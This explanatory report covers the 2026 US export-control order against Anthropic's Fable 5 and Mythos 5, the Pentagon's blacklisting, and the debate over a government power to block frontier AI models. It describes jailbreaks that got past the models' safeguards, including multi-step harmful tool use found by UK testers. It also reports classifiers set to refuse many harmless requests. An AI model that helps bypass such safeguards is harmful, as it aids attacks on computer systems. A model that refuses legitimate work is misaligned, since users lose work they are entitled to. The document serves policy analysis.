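# Government power to block frontier AI models on safety grounds, and the risk of favouritism among developers

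## What it means to restrict an AI developer, and what counts as favouritism

A government can restrict an AI model by stopping its developer from releasing it, or by deciding when, to whom and in what form the developer may release it. In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of two leading American companies because officials feared that the models could help people break into computer systems. It issued an order to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a request to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had moved to exclude Anthropic from military contracts in a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude. Each measure applied to one named company, which raises two questions that are hard to separate: when is a model dangerous enough for a government to hold it back, and how can anyone tell whether officials acted for that reason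 or to hurt a company they dislike?

Anthropic is a party to the main disputes, and it also wants governments to have the power to block models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained about the order it had just received but also endorsed blocking unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic and the government therefore both have a stake in how these events are described.

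### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that makes one. The models in these disputes are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to write prose or computer code. With the right tools, they can also carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training produces a huge set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

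Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public or to chosen customers. Some developers offer hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers and people send requests over the internet. The provider can watch for misuse, change the safeguards quickly or turn the model off. Anthropic offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that the June order covered, in this way. The government's letter reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was cutting off every customer. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Neither the developer nor a government can then get them back, so a similar order could not cut off people who already have copies.

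Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from doing harm with a model's abilities. In the lawsuit over the Pentagon's measures, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described three safeguards on the commercial version of Claude (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, software watches for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and customers agree to a usage policy. The usage policy is only a contract, and Anthropic cannot enforce it against the Pentagon by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes similar safeguards for its own models, along with reviews of suspicious accounts.

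The real-time layer relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. This is difficult in cybersecurity because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. To users, the model seems to refuse reasonable work. A government that demands tighter safeguards is usually also demanding more of these refusals.

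A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one unlocks only requests that are probably harmless, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. OpenAI seems to assume the same. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single AI chip to search for universal jailbreaks of its own safeguards, and it maintains a process for dealing with those found after release. If both companies are right, someone will eventually jailbreak every frontier model in some way, and a government that counts any jailbreak as grounds for a ban can ban whichever model it likes. An agreed scale of severity would narrow that choice,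 but Anthropic says the industry does not have one.

A model's name also doesn't fully identify what a government is restricting. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model and released both on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive security work. A government therefore restricts a combination of abilities, safeguards and audience, and it can act on any of them.

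### The forms a restriction can take

A safety restriction is a government measure that blocks, delays, narrows or reverses a deployment because of the harm the model could do. The bluntest restriction is to refuse a release altogether. The developer then cannot sell a model it has already paid to train, though it may still be able to use it in-house. Customers never had the model, so few will complain. Rivals gain the business it would have won, unless they expect the same refusal for their own next model. The United States has not set up a general system for refusing releases. In his executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

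Delay is milder, but a frontier developer's lead over its rivals may be only a few months. The June 2 order sets up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with outside partners. Losing a month of its lead would hurt the developer significantly and help its closest rival. A delay with no end date is worse, because the developer cannot tell customers when to expect the product and they may sign with a competitor.

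A government can also allow a release but limit who may use the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went at first to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The developer earns a little revenue and learns from the trial, but the government's choice also affects competition between firms that don't make AI. A bank on the list can search its own software for security holes with the best tool available, while a rival bank has to wait. Companies noticed, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership of the "trusted partner" programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

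When a government orders a fix, the product stays on the market or returns to it. The June export controls ended roughly this way, with the government lifting them after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic said its new classifier worked against the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. The developer pays for the engineering, and its customers have more requests refused. Meanwhile, a rival that has not been ordered to fix anything can offer a product that refuses fewer requests, even if its model has the same weakness.

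Withdrawing a model already in use does the most immediate damage to customers, who may have built their own products on it. It can also affect people the order doesn't target. The June 12 order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on users' nationality. Rivals stand to gain the stranded customers overnight. Some will probably return when the model does, but losing a tool without warning gives a company reason to keep a second supplier.

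Lastly, a government can refuse to buy a developer's model. This is not strictly a safety restriction, since everyone else can go on using the model, but it can hurt the developer just as badly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the Pentagon's freedom to pick its own AI vendor as beyond dispute. In an ordinary refusal, the developer loses about the value of the contract, which for Anthropic was up to $200 million over two years under a July 2025 agreement.

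A supply chain risk designation goes further, because it binds contractors as well as agencies. It is a government finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Customers seem to have read it more broadly. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to drop the company's products entirely. A contractor with a great deal of Pentagon revenue and a modest use for Claude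 would find it easy to drop Claude. Around the time of the designation, the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic.

### What counts as favouritism

Favouritism here means treating one firm better or worse than another for reasons unrelated to the risks their models pose. A government can do this by punishing a disfavoured firm, sparing a favoured one, or writing rules that look neutral but that only some firms can meet.

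Punishment is the easiest to recognise because it leaves documents and a company that can sue. In August the district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Government lawyers had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which they attributed largely to Anthropic's hostile tone in the press. A month later an appeals court considered much the same dispute, over a parallel designation under a different law, and rejected the retaliation claim. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority held the Pentagon had enough evidence to think that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

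Sparing a favoured firm is much harder to detect, because there is no order to examine and nobody to bring a lawsuit, and outsiders rarely know what officials knew about the firm they left alone. The usual evidence is a comparator, a similar model or firm whose treatment shows whether officials singled out the restricted one. Anthropic offered several after the June order. Every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, could reproduce the only attack demonstration that had resulted from the jailbreak of Fable 5, and the order covered none of OpenAI's models.

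These are the company's own tests, and even if they are accurate, they don't show that anyone spared OpenAI. Officials may have misjudged Fable 5. Or they may have reasoned that a flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is stronger, regardless of what this particular flaw let through. That reasoning would be about risk, whether or not it was sound.

Rules that look neutral can favour some developers without naming any. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the White House's framework for reviewing new models does this, because the government had not published it and only big companies had read it. Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, were largely absent from the preview. Small developers can hardly prepare for a review under a framework they have not seen. In mid-October, the public still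 did not know which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

The content of a rule can also favour some firms. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to government evaluators and give them computing capacity, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6 Sol. If officials came to expect that of everyone, a company of thirty people might fail for reasons unrelated to its model. But some rules that affect firms unequally address a real danger. A requirement that developers be able to switch a model off would shut out everyone who publishes weights, because published weights are harder to recall.

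Unequal treatment is therefore weak evidence of favouritism on its own. Models differ in what they can do, how well their safeguards hold and who can reach them, and a competent government would take those differences into account. On June 26, for example, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer version, remained unavailable to everyone. This makes more sense when access is considered as well as how dangerous each model is, because a powerful model limited to a few known defenders may be less of a threat than a safeguarded one open to the whole world.

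The same allowance applies between companies. OpenAI had shown the government its plans before launch, whereas Anthropic's models were already public when the jailbreak report arrived, so the two cases called for different measures even if the models were equally risky. The government may still have shown favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, accused it of "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", and an official can have both a sound worry about a model and a grudge against its maker. Whether unequal treatment is favouritism depends on the reasons for it, which outsiders mostly can't see.

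### Timeline of 2026

- March 4: The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk, five days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered it.
- June 2: President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models before release.
- June 12: The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users.
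- June 26: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.
- June 30: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models.
- August 27: A federal district court in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as unlawful retaliation.
- September 25: A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

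## Arguments for and against letting a government block an AI model

If outsiders mostly can't see why officials restrict a company, lawmakers could deny officials that power or grant it on the condition that they disclose their reasons. Anthropic, several think tanks and some of the industry's critics have debated these options since the spring of 2026. Many of them, including some who sharply criticized the June order, want clearer law rather than a complete denial of the power.

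### The case for a blocking power

An AI model can harm people and organisations that, unlike its customers, never chose to deal with its developer. For example, a criminal might use it to break into a hospital's records. The price of the model doesn't reflect the hospital's losses, so developer and customer can both be happy with a release that leaves everyone else worse off. Courts can make a developer pay afterwards, but only if the victim can trace the attack to the model, and probably no company could pay for the damage from an engineered epidemic.

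Competition makes it harder for a developer to hold back alone. If one company spends two extra months on safeguards while its closest rival releases, it loses customers and the public faces a similar model anyway. Amodei warned in September of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Even *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a polemic against trusting Amodei with that question, agrees with him on this point. A rule that binds every developer removes much of the penalty for waiting. Voluntary testing doesn't, because developers can withdraw at any time, as *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out.

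Governments already make the manufacturers of other dangerous products wait for approval. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or run. His preferred example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. He argued that frontier models should likewise have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to stop or reverse the release of any model that fails.

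Until recently Amodei had asked for much less. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might well have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work. The company therefore backed state laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei decided that disclosure was no longer enough after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how serious a threat AI had become to computer security.

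Under Amodei's proposal, qualified outside testers would examine every model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei left the details to a legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay.

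Blocking a release protects against some of these dangers better than others. Criminals and terrorists need access to a model before they can misuse it, so keeping it off the market protects people. But a system could escape control inside the developer's offices, and a developer can automate its research without releasing a model. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode that extra barriers to release would do nothing about the risks of internal use, and would lengthen the time during which nobody outside the company can examine its most advanced models. A power to block deployment would therefore address only some of the dangers Amodei lists, unless it also covered models still in development, as the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would allow.

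The comparison with aircraft has other limits. Aviation standards state in numbers how much load a wing must bear, and regulators refined them over decades of crashes. Nobody has comparable standards for how much help a language model may give an attacker. Under approval regulation, a developer must run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a government licence that depends on the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell found that this approach fits frontier AI badly in several ways. For instance, the regulated product is hard to define, and its potential harms are deeply uncertain.

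Government review may also be too slow for AI. FAA reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), whereas a frontier developer may release several models in one year. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulators, partly because the system is built on the assumption that candidates often don't work and often aren't safe. He wants faster drug approval because AI may make new drugs safer and more predictable, but he sees AI itself differently because he thinks it poses new dangers that appear very quickly. Still, the drug example shows that an agency can remain cautious after the conditions that justified its caution have changed, and an AI regulator could do the same.

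### Objections that would rule out any blocking power

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argued that AI poses uncertainty rather than measurable risk. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for a model with new abilities, so officials have no sound basis for certifying it as safe. If that is right, officials would have no sound way to apply the requirement that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested in the spring, that advanced AI systems be "proven safe" before release.

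Uncertainty about a model's risks is a weaker objection to a law that puts the burden of proof on the government. An evaluator who watches a model break into a well-defended test network has clear evidence of what it can do, even if nobody can quantify the chance of a real attack. If officials refuse to decide under uncertainty, the developer decides instead, with some of the same uncertainty and a financial incentive to go ahead.

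Amodei concedes a related point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and no central authority can gather it. Applied to AI, this argument is mainly about benefits, because officials can test whether a model writes working attack code but can't know everything people would have done with it had it stayed on the market. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the example of the early internet in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), where he argued that no lawmaker foresaw the online shops and small businesses that would be built on it.

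A regulator who has to weigh dangers against benefits will therefore probably undercount the benefits. A law could avoid the weighing by setting a high threshold for harm alone. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) described a draft, circulated by Anthropic, that set the threshold at an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the same draft would make a court consider the harm that blocking would do, so dangers and benefits would still have to be weighed. Someone would also have to predict how attackers will use a model, and the government has few people to do that. Sexton thought the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that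 tests frontier models, was too small for systematic work.

Even a fair review takes time, and foreign developers don't have to wait for it. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* warned in 2023 that a licence requirement would help China close the gap with the United States. How much this matters depends on how long the review takes compared with the American lead. A one-month review would shorten the lead, while one as long as the FAA's would eliminate it. Foreign competition also limits what a block can achieve, since it protects people only until someone abroad releases an equally capable model. Amodei's answer is for democracies to coordinate their rules and keep advanced chips away from adversaries. That might extend the lead, but many governments would have to agree.

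The First Amendment could prevent the US government from requiring approval for AI models. It forbids prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before expressing something. The article on Encode's site raises the possibility that courts could decide models are partly speech. If they did, they might strike down a mandatory approval system without measuring any risk, however fair its procedures were.

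Cato's writers worry that officials would abuse the power to block models. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, predicted that an agency that approves models would punish companies that had fallen out of political favour, much as, in his view, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put drugs through extra reviews for political reasons. Officials could apply pressure just by delaying approval, because a developer that loses money every week it waits will agree to a lot in return for a quick decision. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that an administration could use approval to extract concessions.

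Taken literally, this argument would also justify abolishing the FDA and the FAA. The US government, moreover, already has the discretion to block a model. The June order on Fable 5 rested on export-control law, not on any power to approve models, and the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, described it as a tool now available to "this administration or any future one". Sexton called a government veto over releases "already the status quo". Anyone who doesn't trust officials with a blocking power would therefore have to narrow export controls and procurement law as well as vote down new bills.

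Londoño seems to have shifted in this direction. In May he argued that voluntary guidelines and testing already gave the government the tools it needed. By July he still thought FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but he judged the White House's improvised controls to be worse in some ways, because a formal process at least has to rest on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals. He asked Congress for a law that applies only to significant risks and puts checks on the regulators.

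### Objections to unchecked discretion

Other complaints about the June order count only against careless use of a blocking power. R Street argued that every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" to use whenever one surfaced. But aircraft also have flaws, and the FAA usually orders repairs and grounds a fleet only when the danger is severe. An AI law could similarly require officials to show, before blocking a model, that a flaw could lead to serious harm and that the developer can't fix it in time.

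Blocking a model can also take a tool away from the people who defend computer systems. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, as saying that AI models must be able to help defenders find flaws "or we won't be able to scale our defense against attackers". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many allied governments were relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut off their access.

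This objection is much stronger for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can often repair it before anyone attacks. People cannot be made immune to a new pathogen that quickly, and Amodei suggests that severe biological risks may be harder to manage because attackers have this advantage. A block therefore makes more sense for a model that could help someone build a pathogen than for one that finds software bugs. For a bug-finding model, Sexton's proposal to give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access looks better, although officials would then have to decide which defenders to trust.

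The order also worried foreign customers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message they might take from it as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", and R Street expected other countries to develop their own models in response. Most of this damage probably comes from surprise. Foreign airlines still buy American aircraft even though the FAA can withdraw a design's approval, presumably because they know roughly what would make it do so. R Street wanted rules "durable and predictable enough" for the rest of the world to build on.

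The rule-of-law argument also rests on predictability. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government should act only under rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their powers and plan accordingly. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must be general, public, clear, consistent with one another and possible to obey. He added that they must not apply retroactively or change constantly, and that officials must follow them.

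*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), written for Cato the day after the order, judged it by such standards. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government. Hardly anyone in the industry had expected export controls, and legal researchers had doubted that they suited AI models. Frazier also applied the principle of generality, which requires officials to treat like cases alike. He argued that if Fable 5's cyberattack capabilities justified the order, the administration should have been sending similar letters to other developers.

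A government could meet that last demand by restricting more companies, since a general rule only protects a developer from being treated differently from others. Hayek accepted this, and thought that general bans on poisonous substances, for example, were compatible with a free market if their benefits exceeded their costs. The digital-rights group EFF takes a similar position today. It argued that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic, and it also criticized the administration for cutting back rules on serious AI threats.

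Still, general rules protect less than they seem to when an industry has only a handful of leading firms. A legislator who wanted to hurt one of them could set a computing threshold that only its newest model exceeds, without naming the firm. Rules are also hard to announce in advance while the technology is changing quickly. Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests that a precise list of tests will soon be out of date. But a vague standard, such as Amodei's own phrase "unacceptable risks", lets officials decide case by case, which is what Hayek and Fuller wanted to prevent. The most workable compromise is probably for the statute to fix the grounds and procedure for blocking, while technical staff revise the tests and publish each version before applying it.

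### The charge that developers want to lock in their lead

When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Americans for Prosperity had made the same complaint against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023. Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 speech that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", as quoted in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. In August 2026 David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The DMV issues driving licences in many American states and has a reputation for long queues.

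The theory behind the charge comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm that stands to gain millions from a rule will lobby hard for it, while each of the consumers who pay for the rule loses too little to bother. Established firms seek, among other things, control over entry, because they can charge more when newcomers can't compete. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by his account had not let any new major airline start up since 1938. That board controlled routes and fares, while the FAA oversees safety. Aviation, Amodei's favourite analogy, has therefore had both the kind of regulator he wants and the kind his critics fear.

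The theory partly fits AI, because large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones. Karpf added that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. But Anthropic's rivals have not clearly behaved like members of a cartel. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei's ideas had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

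In the exchange that Fortune covered, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Lawfare noted that he has also repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on small companies away from the frontier. His proposed tests would apply only above the computing threshold. This is a fair answer for start-ups that build small models. It is less convincing for a company just below the threshold that hopes to challenge the leaders, because it would face the full cost of testing as soon as it began to catch up.

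The draft bill that leaked in October complicates Sacks's charge against Anthropic. Hashim reported that the bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. A company that hoped to use this power against its rivals would presumably want it to be easier to use. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If Hashim is right, Anthropic did act out of self-interest, but nearly the opposite kind from what Sacks alleged. Stigler's theory covers that case too, because an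 industry can benefit from a regulator too weak to act as well as from one that keeps newcomers out.

The case for a blocking power doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Sexton makes much the same case from outside the industry. Karpf, who believes that Amodei is sincere, concludes that the government should enforce the rules because the industry can't regulate itself. He criticises Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company. Karpf writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would eventually apply to work there, while evaluators on matching salaries would depend on the industry's own funders. This is a serious objection to letting companies arrange their own supervision, and if anything it supports a stronger role for government.

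But a stronger government could also abuse its power for political ends, and the remedies for that risk conflict with the remedies for developers' influence. Sexton wrote that the White House can interfere if CAISI decides which models to block. Private auditors would be further from the White House, but the developers would pay them, and they might approve models without proper scrutiny. A public agency is not necessarily independent of developers either. Tech Policy Press argued that CAISI's evaluations are not free of industry influence. In his essay, Amodei accepts either a government agency or private evaluators whom the government authorises and inspects. Congress would therefore have to decide whether it is more worried about influence from the developers or from the president.

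## Export-control orders and the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

Congress has not made that choice, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's frontier models anyway. The department relied on export-control law, which exists mainly to keep militarily useful technology away from foreign adversaries. Several lawyers who studied the order doubted that this law covers people who only use a model over the internet. Anthropic still obeyed within hours, and the department withdrew the order a week after one of the company's customers sued over it.

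### How an export control can apply to a single company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for US controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It largely wrote existing government policy into law, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

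For many products, exporters check a public list to see whether they need a licence. If a type of machine tool needs a licence for China, every American company that sells one there must get it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced models on this list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore came out with no export restrictions.

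BIS can also restrict a product because of who might obtain it and how they might use it. To do this, it can send an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Brian Egan wrote that Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and often follows them with public restrictions. Secrecy presumably helps because a buyer who saw the restriction coming could stock up.

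Under BIS's *Export*, the section of the regulations that defines the term, a company can export controlled technology or source code without sending anything abroad. If it reveals the material to a foreigner on American soil, the rules count that as an export to the foreigner's own country. This is called a deemed export. An engineer in California who shows restricted blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office may need the same licence as one who sends them to Shanghai. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees. Many of the licences involve scientific research, where the employer knows whom it has hired, but the provider of an online service may never learn its users' identities or immigration status.

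### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Just Security. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. Semafor also mentioned warnings from other companies (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), and Baran reported that reviewers at the National Security Agency had concerns too (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

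According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass, but he failed to persuade them. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic now needed an individual licence to send either model out of the United States, transfer it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including the company's own staff. The requirement had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

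Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's usual online portal. But officials must start from a presumption of refusal under section 744.22 of the regulations, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges if Anthropic disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relied on a Bloomberg report.

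Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because the order barred foreigners from using them and it could not check users' nationality in real time. It would also have needed to know each person's immigration status, because the order exempted foreigners with permanent residence. Many people also used the models without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that companies had connected the models to their own sales platforms and coding tools, which could automatically send requests on behalf of a foreign employee or contractor. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties and there was no grace period, shutting the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply.

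The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Officials feared that people would use a jailbroken Fable 5 to attack computer systems, which an American criminal can do as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, every American would have kept access to the allegedly unsafe model, while the foreign researchers on Anthropic's staff would have lost it. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the company's foreign staff might exclude some of the people it needed to repair the flaw. Officials may have expected a complete shutdown all along, but export law gave them no direct way to order one.

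### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks gave the administration's side, which Rozenshtein reported. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

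Anthropic presented the order as the result of a misunderstanding over something minor. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order and found a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities in it. It argued that recalling models over flaws of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

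By June 30 Anthropic was describing the same report in slightly more serious terms. It said that besides finding vulnerabilities, the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit one. This code may be what Sacks meant by a cyber weapon. If so, he and Anthropic were probably disagreeing about how much the same code mattered. Anthropic answered that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models, could write the same demonstration. The government has not published anything that would let outsiders check either description.

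Some independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Xander Davies, who leads its team that attacks AI safeguards, wrote on June 9 that his colleagues had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within a few hours (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jailbreak drew harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days of work it sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps using software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that no tester had yet found a universal one. It is less consistent with the company's statement three days later that all the jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or minor, unless Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses that the institute found. Nobody has shown that the institute's findings influenced Lutnick's decision.

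The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act. Sacks said Anthropic had refused a request to act. According to IBTimes UK, a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier notice of any national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials had raised the jailbreak as a technical problem without mentioning national security. But a 90-minute deadline would have given Anthropic enough time to switch the model off and far too little to build and test a new safeguard instead.

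On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick to settle these points in a letter of twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked when officials had first told the developer of their concern, whether officials had requested a voluntary fix, and what technical evaluations they had used. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, which bears on whether Commerce singled Anthropic out.

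On the public evidence, skilled testers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards with a few days' work, which is a real weakness. There is much less support for calling it an emergency. That depends on whether Amazon's technique gave attackers something they could not get from a weaker model, and only Anthropic has published tests of this.

### How the order ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the European Commission warned that they "should not be discriminatory".

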